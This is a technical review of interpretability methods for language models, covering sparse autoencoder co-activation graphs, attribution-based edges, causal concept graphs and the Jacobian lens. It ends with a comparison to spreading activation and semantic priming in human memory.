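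An autoencoder's sparsity penalty can keep the features for related concepts from being active together. Suppose the model represents Jupiter as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "planet" and one for what is particular to Jupiter. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each direction activates both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2 (leaving out $\lambda$). If it instead has a Jupiter feature that points halfway between the two directions, that feature alone can rebuild the same activation at strength $\sqrt 2$, for a penalty of about 1.41. The planet feature is then inactive whenever the text is about Jupiter. The cosine between the planet and Jupiter features is 0.71, so a similarity graph would link them, but a graph of features that are active together would not.

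### Edges from activity together

To count how often features are active together, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, treat a feature as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds a threshold set for that feature. The weight of an edge is the Jaccard index,

$$J_{ab} = \frac{n_{ab}}{n_a + n_b - n_{ab}}$$

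where $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of sentences that contain each feature and $n_{ab}$ is the number that contain both. The index is the share of sentences with at least one of the two features that have both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reads 10,000 sentences and its Jupiter feature is active in 40 of them. The table compares this feature with three others. The chance column gives the expected number of sentences in which both features would be active if they were unrelated. For the "bank" feature, which is active in 400 sentences, this is $40 \times 400 / 10{,}000 = 1.6$.

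| Feature (invented data) | Sentences with the feature | Sentences also with Jupiter | Expected by chance | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gas giant | 25 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.44 |
| bank | 400 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.005 |
| comma | 9,000 | 36 | 36 | 0.004 |

If links were ranked by how often two features appear together, the comma would be Jupiter's closest associate. The Jaccard index corrects for how common the comma is and leaves "gas giant" as the only strong link. "Bank" appears with Jupiter about as often as chance predicts, so a careful researcher would not draw an edge between them.

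Counting which words appear together in text could produce much the same map as linking features that activate together. If sentences that mention Jupiter often mention gas giants, features that respond to those words will be active together even if neither affects the other. One concept can also be split across several features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes feature families, groups of features that tend to activate together and may represent different aspects of one concept. A dense cluster around Jupiter might therefore be several features of one concept rather than several linked concepts.

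Winnicki and colleagues built their graph from a biology textbook, using public dictionaries of about 65,000 features each for layers 20 and 21 of a Gemma model. Many active features track punctuation, formatting or other generic matters. To filter these out, the researchers compared activity on the biology book with activity on a history textbook and a geology textbook, and kept 30,000 features. They then used an automated review to check whether each feature's supposed concept was visible in the sentences that activated it, whether it belonged to biology, and whether it was distinctive enough.

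The resulting graph largely followed the book's organisation. When features were counted together by sentence, 87% of the total edge weight connected features that belonged mainly to the same chapter. The share was only 23% when they were counted by whole chapter, presumably because features from many different topics then count as appearing together. The layout never used the chapter labels as a target, but the filter favoured features concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters. Such features mostly appear with others from the same part of the book, so some of the 87% comes from the selection. A graph of plain word counts might also recover the chapters, since they are a property of the text, and comparing the two graphs would show how much the model's features add.

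The project also labelled the links automatically, which revealed another way to misread a map. A feature labelled "yellow" was linked to one for national parks, but the sentences behind the link were mostly about Yellowstone and had little to do with the colour.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, took the further step of intervening on what their graph had found. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, prompts about the capitals, currencies and languages of ten countries. Within each prompt they computed the correlation between the activity of feature $i$ in one layer and feature $j$ in the next, across the prompt's tokens, and drew an edge if

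$$\mathrm{corr}\big(f_i^{(\ell)}, f_j^{(\ell+1)}\big) > 0.9$$

Removing features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text split the graph into separate components, some of which seemed to stand for a country or a relation. Setting the China component to zero made the model answer a question about China's capital with other capitals, such as Madrid. Also strengthening the Nigeria component changed the answer to Abuja. Swaps between countries worked 96% of the time on average, and changing both country and relation worked 90% of the time. In tests with verbs and transformations such as the past tense, swapping the verb worked only 48% of the time.

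This is good evidence that the components affect the answer, and Deng and colleagues ran these swaps on different prompts from the ones they had used to find the components. It is much weaker evidence about the edges. A prompt has few tokens, and two features that are active only on the word "China" will have a correlation of 1 whether or not the first contributes to the second. The interventions acted on whole components, so they didn't test individual edges. Deng and colleagues also found that they couldn't rely on the automatic labels to choose components. None of the components from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain.

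### Edges from estimated influence

An edge with a direction needs an estimate of how much one feature changes another. If $x$ is the activation at an earlier layer and $f_j$ is a feature at a later one, the standard estimate is

$$I_{i \to j}(x) = f_i(x)\; d_i^\top \nabla_x f_j$$

The gradient $\nabla_x f_j$ describes how feature $j$ responds to small changes in $x$. Multiplying it by the direction and strength of feature $i$ estimates how much of $j$'s activity would disappear without $i$, if the network responds roughly linearly. A negative value means $i$ suppresses $j$. Attribution graphs combine many such estimates into a map of how a model processes one prompt.

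Templeton and colleagues used the same calculation with the score of an output word in place of $f_j$. Their prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and the answer was Sacramento. The five features whose removal affected the answer most were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These features would have been hard to find by activity alone, since the Lakers feature was the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th. Eight of the ten features that the gradient estimate ranked highest were among the ten with the largest effects, compared with three of the ten most active features. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the method found no interesting intermediate concepts.

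Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that records of a model's feature activity and outputs are usually not enough to determine what an intervention will do. Ordinary prompts vary a model's activations only in certain directions. Two networks could behave identically on all of those activations and still respond differently when a researcher pushes an activation in another direction, as removing or strengthening a feature often does.

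They also measured the gap on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that an activity-based method ranked first barely changed this. Removing the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the answer. When removing a single feature had any effect, gradient estimates correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear fit to the activity. The linear fit did worse than guessing, probably in part because it used only the last position in the prompt and so predicted no change for features active elsewhere. These tests measured each feature's effect on the answer, so an edge between two features would need its own check, but the proof gives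 no reason to trust co-activation more there.

Winnicki and colleagues built a second, directed graph of their biology features. It relies on a transcoder, a sparse network trained to map the activations at one layer to those at the next. For a chosen sentence, the edge from feature $a$ at layer 20 to feature $b$ at layer 21 has the weight

$$F_{ab} = \sum_{p}\sum_k g_{p,a}\; A^{+}_{ak}\; t_{p,k}\; G^{+}_{bk}\; g_{p,b}$$

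The sums run over the tokens $p$ of the sentence and the units $k$ of the transcoder. The factors $g_{p,a}$ and $g_{p,b}$ are each 1 if their feature is active on the token and 0 otherwise. $A^{+}_{ak}$ measures how well the direction of $a$ matches the pattern that unit $k$ responds to, $t_{p,k}$ is how active the unit is, and $G^{+}_{bk}$ measures how well the unit's output matches $b$. Jupiter would have an edge to storm only if both features were active on the same token, along with a unit that responds to Jupiter and adds storm.

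This is stronger than counting because the edge requires a specific route between the features. It is still an estimate from weights and activity, made without intervening on the model. The plus signs mean the formula discards negative matches, so the graph could not show a suppressing feature, like the one in the Turkish example, as suppressing. Winnicki and colleagues don't claim the graph gives the model's unique causal structure. They propose adding attribution-based edges, as in attribution graphs, and extending the method beyond a single pair of layers.

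### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, make the bolder claim that their graphs capture causal dependencies between concepts as a model reasons. They ran GPT-2 Medium on 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks and, for each question, averaged the activations at layer 12 of 24 over all tokens. They trained an autoencoder with 256 features, exactly 13 of which are active on any question, and used the 64 most frequently active features as graph nodes.

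To find the edges, they put the feature activities in a table $C$, with one row per question and one column per feature, and looked for a matrix of weights $W$ such that

$$C \approx CW$$

Each feature's activity is modeled as a weighted sum of the other features' activities. One penalty keeps most weights at zero, and another rules out loops in the resulting directed graph. The three graphs had between 226 and 260 edges.

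Meherab and colleagues then scored the graphs by removing features. They divided the effect of removing the features with the most outgoing edges by the effect of removing random features, and called the average ratio the Causal Fidelity Score. Their method scored 5.65, compared with 2.48 for choosing the most active features and 1.03 for choosing at random. A method they describe as similar to ROME's causal tracing scored 3.38, but it did no tracing and only ranked features by how much their activity varied.

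The removal never takes place in GPT-2 Medium. Meherab and colleagues set a feature to zero in the table $C$ and recalculate $CW$. Since the activities are never negative and the score counts only weights above 0.01, the measured effect of feature $i$ reduces to

$$\Delta_i = \Big(\sum_n C_{ni}\Big)\cdot \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j \in D_i} W_{ij}$$

where $D_i$ is the set of features that $i$ points to. This is the feature's total activity multiplied by the average weight of its outgoing edges. The score therefore tests whether features with many outgoing edges have large effects according to those same edges, and a high value is close to guaranteed.

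The random features make the comparison even easier, because many of them have no outgoing edges and therefore no effect. In those cases the score divides by a minimum value of 0.001 and caps the ratio at 10, so almost any feature with outgoing edges gets the maximum. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reach the cap and conclude that the true score is, if anything, higher. But they also suggest drawing the random features only from those with outgoing edges, which could well lower the score.

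Even with a better score, the edges would be hard to interpret as causes, because all 64 features come from the same layer. A feature at layer 12 can affect later layers, but it can't change another feature at layer 12, which the earlier layers have already computed. Any dependence between the two has to come from something earlier, from the questions, or possibly from the autoencoder. Because the autoencoder keeps exactly 13 features active, another feature must switch off whenever one more switches on.

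The results for LogiQA, a benchmark of logic puzzles, raise further doubts. Its graph had the highest score, 5.77, which Meherab and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's cleaner deductive structure. But their LogiQA prompts had almost no words, because the puzzle text was in a separate field of the data, so the model had hardly anything to deduce from.

The graphs may still be a compact summary of which features tend to vary together. To show that an edge from "Jupiter" to "storm" is causal, an experiment would have to remove the Jupiter feature at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium and find that a storm feature at a later layer weakens more than it does when other features of similar strength are removed.

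## Reading related concepts in the middle layers

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the model's own vocabulary as its list of concepts, so researchers don't have to use a lot of compute to train a feature dictionary and then work out what each feature means. For every token, it gives the direction in a layer's activations that makes the model more likely to output that token, immediately or later in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the method in July 2026 and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher could apply it at the end of the largest-planet question to see whether "storm" or "moon" ranks highly in the middle layers, before the model answers.

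### An average over many contexts

A small change to the residual stream at one position in a middle layer affects the final layer both at that position and, through attention, at later ones. For each pair of positions, a Jacobian matrix describes the effect, and the J-lens uses the average of many such matrices:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

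Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final-layer vector at the same or a later position $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 128-token passages of text similar to a model's training data. This gives one matrix per layer, which they can reuse on any prompt.

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last steps:

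$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

A single matrix replaces all the remaining layers. Like the logit lens, this method produces a ranked list of tokens. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction for one token, called that token's J-lens vector.

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt combines the words a direction generally makes the model more likely to output with effects specific to how the model uses the concept in that prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strengthening a Jupiter direction raises the score of "Jupiter" by 2 in each of three prompts. One prompt asks how many letters the planet's name has, so in that prompt the score of "seven" also rises by 3. On average, the direction adds 2 to "Jupiter" but only 1 to "seven". Over 1,000 varied prompts, the average effect on "seven" would almost disappear.

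The J-lens averages Jacobians over unrelated text, so what remains should not depend on any particular question. Hernandez and colleagues instead built their maps by averaging Jacobians within one relation. With only ten passages, the J-lens recovered known intermediate concepts better than the logit lens did, and adding more passages improved the results modestly.

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting hanging crookedly on a wall. In the middle of the word "crookedly", "orange" ranked first in the readout across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near the top. Neither word was in the instruction or the copied sentence. Readouts at other layers included "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking". In the last few layers, the readout changed to the ending of "crookedly", which the model was about to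 write.

### Comparison with the logit and tuned lenses

The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged. The two give similar readouts in the last several layers, where little computation remains, but differ more the earlier the layer.

The tuned lens also fits a linear map and an offset for each layer, but trains them to predict the model's final output. This makes it good at anticipating the answer but poor at showing the steps before it. On the question whose unstated middle step was Mars, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model onward, so Mars never reached first place. In the earliest layers, almost all of its advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output came from the offset, which is the same for every input.

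Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required the model to compute a known concept that was neither in the text nor the next word of the output. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-hop questions and for passages that evoked an unnamed concept, and larger for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens found almost none of the concepts in the evocative passages or the rhymes, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

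The J-lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, so a word high on its list is not necessarily one the model is about to output. This isn't a defect if the purpose is to see intermediate concepts. On two-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction given by either of the other lenses.

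An independent test on an open model gave a similar result, though on only one prompt. *J-Space* also applies the J-lens to Gemma 3 4B on the prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" moved up at layer 25. The J-lens showed the animal several layers earlier than the logit lens did.

### Swapping one concept for another

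J-lens vectors can also change what an activation encodes. To replace one concept with another, Gurnee and colleagues use a coordinate swap. They put the J-lens vectors of the two concepts side by side in a matrix $V$ and calculate

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The two numbers in $c$ are the amounts of the two vectors that best account for $h$, and $\sigma$ exchanges them.

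For a small invented example, let the vector for Jupiter be $(1, 0)$ and the vector for Neptune $(0.6, 0.8)$. They overlap, with a cosine of 0.6. The activation $h = (4.6, 0.8)$ contains 4 units of Jupiter and 1 of Neptune, because

$$4\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8) = (4.6, 0.8)$$

The swap turns $c = (4, 1)$ into $(1, 4)$. It removes 3 units of Jupiter and adds 3 of Neptune:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = (4.6, 0.8) - 3\,(1, 0) + 3\,(0.6, 0.8) = (3.4, 3.2)$$

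A real activation has thousands of dimensions, and the swap leaves everything outside the plane of these two vectors unchanged.

The pseudoinverse is necessary because the vectors overlap. Projecting the original activation onto Neptune's vector gives $4.6 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 3.4$, although the activation contains only 1 unit of Neptune. The other 2.4 comes from Jupiter. Swapping the projections would therefore move the wrong amount of each concept.

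The swap does nothing if the activation contains equal amounts of both concepts, and little if it contains only slightly more of the original one. This fits the experiments, where swaps changed many of the model's answers and most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens vector. In those cases, the model might not have been using the concept, or it might have represented it in a different direction from the J-lens vector.

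### The J-space

A vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors can reproduce practically any activation. Such a sum would reveal little about which concepts are active. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, with no negative amounts:

$$h \approx \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

Here $v_i$ is a J-lens vector, $a_i$ is its amount, and $S$ is a set of at most $k$ tokens, usually no more than 25. The J-space is the set of all activations that such a sum can produce exactly, not a separate part of the network. Every activation splits into the closest point in the J-space, called its J-space component, and a remainder.

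To estimate how many J-lens vectors are active at once, the researchers found the point at which adding another one improved the reconstruction less than adding a random direction. In the middle layers, the median was about 25. Together, these vectors explained at most 10% more of the variance in the activations than random directions did. The researchers also computed a vector for each concept by recording the model's activation after "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, then subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. A median of only 6% to 7% of such a vector's variance lay in the J-space.

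The lens would probably miss most of the variance in the model's representation of Jupiter. But variance measures how much an activation changes across inputs, so the small component the lens captures could still matter a good deal for some answers. Sparse autoencoders give some idea of what lies outside the J-space. Only a small fraction of their features aligned with it, and the rest mostly tracked grammar and other low-level properties of the text.

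The readouts were useful only in a band of layers from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues call this band the workspace, by analogy with a theory of consciousness in which many brain processes share a small amount of information. Below 38%, the scores resembled noise, and the top word changed from one position to the next about as often as expected by chance. Within the band, a few words stood out and tended to stay at the top over several positions. Above 92%, the lens mostly listed the next token.

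These measurements all rely on the J-lens, so the lower boundary might reflect the lens more than the model. To check this, the researchers took 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They filled the blank with a blend of two countries' input vectors and gradually shifted the blend from one country to the other. In early layers, the activation moved gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This test didn't use the J-lens, so something does seem to change in the model at about that depth, though related concepts could still be present earlier.

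### From one word to a whole category

Several vectors can represent one concept together, so the figure of 25 active vectors is not a count of concepts. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested capacity more directly by giving the model lists of 80 words and applying the lens at every comma. They counted a listed word as present if it ranked among the top 25 in any layer of the band.

In one list that began with "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean" at the comma after that first word. No other animal had appeared yet, so a single word was enough to bring up a group of related words. After eight animals, animal names dominated the readout, including some that had not yet appeared in the list.

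With lists of unrelated words, about six of the words read so far were present at any comma, counting across all the layers in the band. Any single layer contained only one or two. The total stayed the same as the list grew, because older words dropped out. With lists from a single category, nearly all 80 words were present within the first few items, before the model had read most of them.

Gurnee and colleagues think that the model represents the category the words share, and that this representation shows up in the lens as words belonging to that category. The result doesn't show that the model can remember 80 words if they are all animals, because the lens also shows words that the model hasn't read.

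The way the readout responded to a change of category supports this explanation. In one test, the list went from eight animals to eight colours. After the first colour, colour words dominated the readout and most of the animals had gone. The same pattern appeared in lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each from a different category. A category's words appeared at the start of its block, stayed throughout, and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. Individual words also stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, as long as the category didn't change. They seem to disappear because a new category arrives rather than because time passes.

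When the researchers told the model to think about two unrelated concepts at once, both could appear at the same position. The model was less able to maintain one concept while silently solving a multi-step arithmetic problem, so the limit on what it can hold at once may depend on the task's difficulty as well as the number of concepts.

The "shark" result is the experiment's most suggestive finding for a network of associations. The model may have activated "whale" and "ocean" as separate concepts after reading "shark", or their J-lens vectors may overlap with whatever "shark" activates. The ranking depends on projections, which include this overlap. In the example with Jupiter and Neptune, Neptune had a projection of 3.4 with only 1 unit present, because the 4 units of Jupiter contributed the other 2.4. A list of related words could therefore reflect similar directions, concepts that are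 active together, or both.

The experiment also didn't intervene on "shark", so it doesn't show that one concept on the list activated another. One test would be to remove the shark direction early in the band and measure how much of "ocean" remains later, using the amounts from the sparse sum instead of the ranks. Comparing this with removing the direction for an unrelated animal would help separate the influence of "shark" from that of animals in general.

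### Concepts without a word of their own

Like the logit lens, the J-lens covers only single tokens, so "gas giant" and "Great Red Spot" have no vectors of their own. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. The J-lens shows this concept as two separate tokens, "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to recognise that they belong together.

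The researchers also describe methods for deriving similar vectors for words and phrases of several tokens, but expect that these methods can be improved. A vector for "gas giant" would let a researcher look for the phrase directly and swap it with another. Such vectors would not help with concepts that have no settled name, or that the model spreads over many loosely related words. The researchers suspect that some of their swaps failed because the concept was active in a direction that no single-token vector matches.

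The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the number belongs to the legs, and one with "Jupiter", "Saturn", "storm" and "rings" doesn't show which planet has which feature. The J-lens can identify the nodes of a concept network and roughly which are active together, but not the edges that represent influence between them.

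A concept's absence from the list is also only weak evidence that the model lacks the information. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, yet the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear. The model must have had some representation of line length in both cases. At some positions, the top words made no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether this was noise or meaningful content they failed to recognise.

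### What the averaging favours

Two mathematical analyses examine what an average of so many Jacobians represents. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the J-lens as a prediction of the model's future states. Let $f(h)$ be the average final-layer vector at the current and later positions, given an activation $h$ at some earlier layer. Across many activations, the straight-line approximation with the smallest squared error has the slope

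$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The J-lens doesn't fit a line to the data in this way. It averages the local slopes, $\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]$. To connect the two, Yan and colleagues use integration by parts, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,\nabla \log p(h)^\top\big]$$

where $p(h)$ is the probability density of the activations. If the activations follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $\nabla \log p(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$. Substituting this on the right-hand side gives exactly $W^*$. Under that assumption, the J-lens is the best linear prediction of what the final layer will contain, on average, from now on.

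A one-dimensional example shows why the assumption matters. Take $f(h) = h^3$. If $h$ has a standard normal distribution, the average slope of $f$ is 3, and the best-fitting line also has a slope of 3. If $h$ is always either 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the line through the two points has a slope of 1.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that activations in transformers are far from normally distributed, because a few values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. This weakens the exact result, but Yan and colleagues treat it as one source of error, alongside the error from approximating a curved function with a straight line. Both errors became smaller towards the output in the open model Qwen3-8B, so Yan and colleagues' interpretation is more plausible for later layers than for early ones.

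Ostrow and colleagues ask instead which directions survive the averaging. An average matrix need not resemble any of the matrices that went into it, and in four open models, the average Jacobian stretched its inputs quite differently from the individual ones. They write $K_{c,\tau}$ for the Jacobian in context $c$ from one position to another $\tau$ tokens later, and $G_c$ for its average over those distances. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they define

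$$a = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}v\rVert, \qquad \rho_\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}, \qquad \rho_c = \frac{\lVert J v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c v\rVert}$$

The first number, $a$, is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer. The other two lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect points the same way at different later positions, and $\rho_c$ is high if it points the same way in different contexts. When multiplied together, the numerators and denominators cancel, which leaves

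$$\lVert J v\rVert = a\,\rho_\tau\,\rho_c$$

The J-lens therefore favours directions with large, steady effects. The topic of a document is a good candidate because it stays the same over many tokens. The grammatical type of the next word changes constantly, so its effects would tend to cancel out. If a direction pushed the final layer one way at one token and the opposite way at the next, its $\rho_\tau$ would be close to 0, however strong each push was.

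They tested the theory on artificial sequences generated by hidden states, whose persistence and speed of change they could set. They trained small two-layer transformers on these sequences and checked whether the lens ranked the hidden states in the order the theory predicted. It did in nearly every run, although the results were noisier when they varied how consistent the effects were across contexts. They didn't test their predictions on a trained language model, which is much more complicated.

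If the theory carries over, it changes how to interpret two findings about Claude. The J-space's small share of the variance would not be surprising, since a direction can have a large, steady effect on later layers while varying little itself, though the theory doesn't require the share to be small. The scarcity of grammatical features in the J-space could also come partly from the averaging. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of modified lenses that pick up effects that change quickly from token to token, and in their small transformers these lenses brought out different hidden states.

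In an analysis of the model's weights, Gurnee and colleagues found that MLPs in the middle layers amplify J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions, but don't amplify the output directions of single neurons more than random ones. They interpret this as a sign that the model broadcasts J-lens concepts widely to later computations. That may be right, but the same caution applies here, because a lens that favours directions with large effects on the final layer would be expected to find directions that the layers in between amplify.

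The average also gives equal weight to position pairs that have little influence on each other. Yan and colleagues found that a small number of pairs accounted for most of the sensitivity in Qwen3-8B. Many were pairs of neighbouring positions, and others involved a few positions that affected, or were affected by, many others. They rebuilt the lens from only the most sensitive 20% of pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position at which the required concept ranked in the top ten. Averaged over six tasks, the count rose from 18.7 to 22.1. It rose from 4.7 to 6.4 for passages that evoked a concept, but fell slightly, from 16.6 to 16.4, for two-hop questions. They describe the work as still in progress, and these figures give little reason to expect the filtered lens to show more of the steps between a question and its answer.

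### Looking into earlier layers

The noise in the first third of the model is puzzling, because early MLPs contributed many of a name's attributes in the experiments on subject enrichment. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers lack concepts that the model could put into words or whether the J-lens fails to read them. Yan and colleagues measured the largest errors far from the output, which favours the second explanation.

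A variant called the R-lens is meant to reduce these errors. Computing a Jacobian means working backwards through every layer between the output and the layer being studied, and errors can build up on the way. The R-lens simplifies this backward calculation without changing how the model itself runs. It treats the divisor in each normalisation step and part of each MLP's nonlinear function as constants, and where an MLP multiplies two signals, it splits the effect evenly between them.

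One prompt used to test the R-lens is "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", where the unstated concept is Mars. Across the test questions, the R-lens had no advantage over the J-lens on the smallest open models. On larger models it ranked the unstated concepts higher, especially in the first half of the layers, and the gain was biggest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. On nearly every model, removing the R-lens directions for the unstated concepts also reduced accuracy on 30 two-hop questions more than removing the J-lens directions did. The early readouts are therefore unlikely to be just noise that looks meaningful.

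The R-lens listed "basketball" by layer 4 at the name in "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", while the J-lens listed it by layer 20. The R-lens listed "Japan" by layer 2 at "sushi" in "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", while the J-lens listed it by layer 14. Both look like subject enrichment. "Japan" is also the bridge entity in the second prompt, but it may appear by layer 2 only because the model associates sushi with Japan, and it could well also appear in a sentence about sushi that has nothing to do with countries.

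## Comparison with spreading activation in human memory

In the word-list experiment, the word "shark" alone brought "whale" and "ocean" into the J-lens readout. Similarly, people recognise a word faster just after reading a related one, such as "tiger" after "lion". Psychologists call this semantic priming, and their best-known explanation is spreading activation, the theory that activating one concept in memory partly activates its neighbours. The theory makes predictions that researchers could also test in language models, but so far they have tested only some of them.

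### The theory and its predictions

Collins and Loftus (1975) built on earlier work by Quillian, who wanted to show how a computer could store and process meaning the way people do. In their theory, memory is a network of concepts joined by links. A memory search spreads activation from two or more concepts until the paths meet. Paths from "Jupiter" and "storm", for example, might meet at the Great Red Spot. The theory explains priming the same way, because reading "lion" sends some activation to "tiger" before the word "tiger" appears.

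Spreading activation theory predicts that an active concept activates its neighbours, and that the effect weakens gradually with distance (Koriat, 1981). Activation should also be able to pass through a concept that nobody mentions. For example, "lion" should slightly activate "stripes", because lions are linked to tigers and tigers to stripes.

Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, simulate this process with a simple rule. At each step, a node keeps a fraction $r$ of its activation and divides the rest among its neighbours in proportion to the weights of the links:

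$$a_j(t+1) = r\,a_j(t) + (1-r)\sum_i a_i(t)\,\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{ik}}$$

Here $a_j(t)$ is the activation of node $j$ at step $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between $i$ and $j$. For example, "lion", "tiger" and "stripes" could form a chain with equal weights and $r = 0.5$. If "lion" starts with 100 units, "lion" and "tiger" each have 50 after one step. After two steps, "lion" has 37.5, "tiger" has 50, and "stripes" has 12.5.

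If "tiger" had ten equal links instead of two, "stripes" would have only 2.5 units after the second step. In Anderson's (1983) version of the theory, a concept with many links sends less activation down each one, and retrieval takes longer.

### Priming in people

Many of the experiments use the lexical decision task, in which a person sees a word and then decides whether a second string of letters is a word. People accept "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "bread", an effect called priming. Sereno (1991) cites a study that found priming when the second word appeared 40 milliseconds after the first, which leaves little time for a deliberate guess. Another study, in which people read the second word aloud, found no priming when the first was shown for 75 or 112.5 milliseconds.

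The evidence on distance is weaker. *spreadr*, which introduces a software package for these simulations, compares simulated activation with people's response times for 200 pairs of words. People responded faster to words that received more activation, but the correlations were only about −0.25 to −0.27, so the simulation accounted for 6% or 7% of the variation in response times.

Priming through an unmentioned concept, called mediated priming, took longer to establish. Balota and Lorch reported in 1986 that "lion" helped people read "stripes" aloud but didn't speed up lexical decisions. McNamara and Altarriba (1988), in *Depth of spreading activation revisited*, found mediated priming in lexical decisions too. According to *Internally- and externally-driven network transitions*, it appears in lexical decisions only if the experiment contains no directly related pairs, and when people read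 the words aloud it is always weaker than direct priming. The theory predicts the weaker effect but doesn't so easily explain why other pairs in the experiment should matter, so people's strategies probably play a part.

"Lion" and "stripes" may also occur together in text often enough for people to link them directly, without going through "tiger". *The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming* describes an experiment by Hayes and Bissett that avoids this problem by using invented words. People learned to associate each word in list A with one in list B and one in list C. They later responded faster to B and C words that shared a partner in list A, although they had never learned those words as a pair. This supports spreading activation, but the paper also cites evidence that people sometimes connect the two words only after recognising the second.

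### Priming in language models

These experiments are hard to repeat on a language model because an ordinary transformer has no reaction time to measure. It runs the same layers for every token, whether or not the next word is easy to predict. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) makes a similar point and describes how researchers test for priming instead. In one study, they put a prime before a sentence with a hidden word and checked how the prime changed the predictions of BERT, an early language model.

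Most of this work concerns grammar. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) found that the grammatical structure of one sentence affected how GPT-2 Large processed the next more strongly when their verbs had similar meanings, as happens in people. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) tested three models with sentences like "The pilot gave a map to the guard". In a hand-checked sample, the models used this structure more often after an unrelated sentence that had it than with no preceding text. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant when the comparison was with a preceding sentence that had a different structure.

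Even a strong effect of "doctor" on "nurse" would be poor evidence for spreading activation in a model. Attention can retrieve information from the position of "doctor" at any later point in the text, so the effect doesn't require the lingering activation that the theory describes.

A test of mediated priming would be more informative, but none appears to have been published for a language model. Researchers could measure whether "lion" makes "stripes" more likely, then remove the direction for "tiger" in the middle layers and check whether the effect shrinks. The prime and target words would need to rarely occur together, since the model could otherwise have learned to connect them directly.

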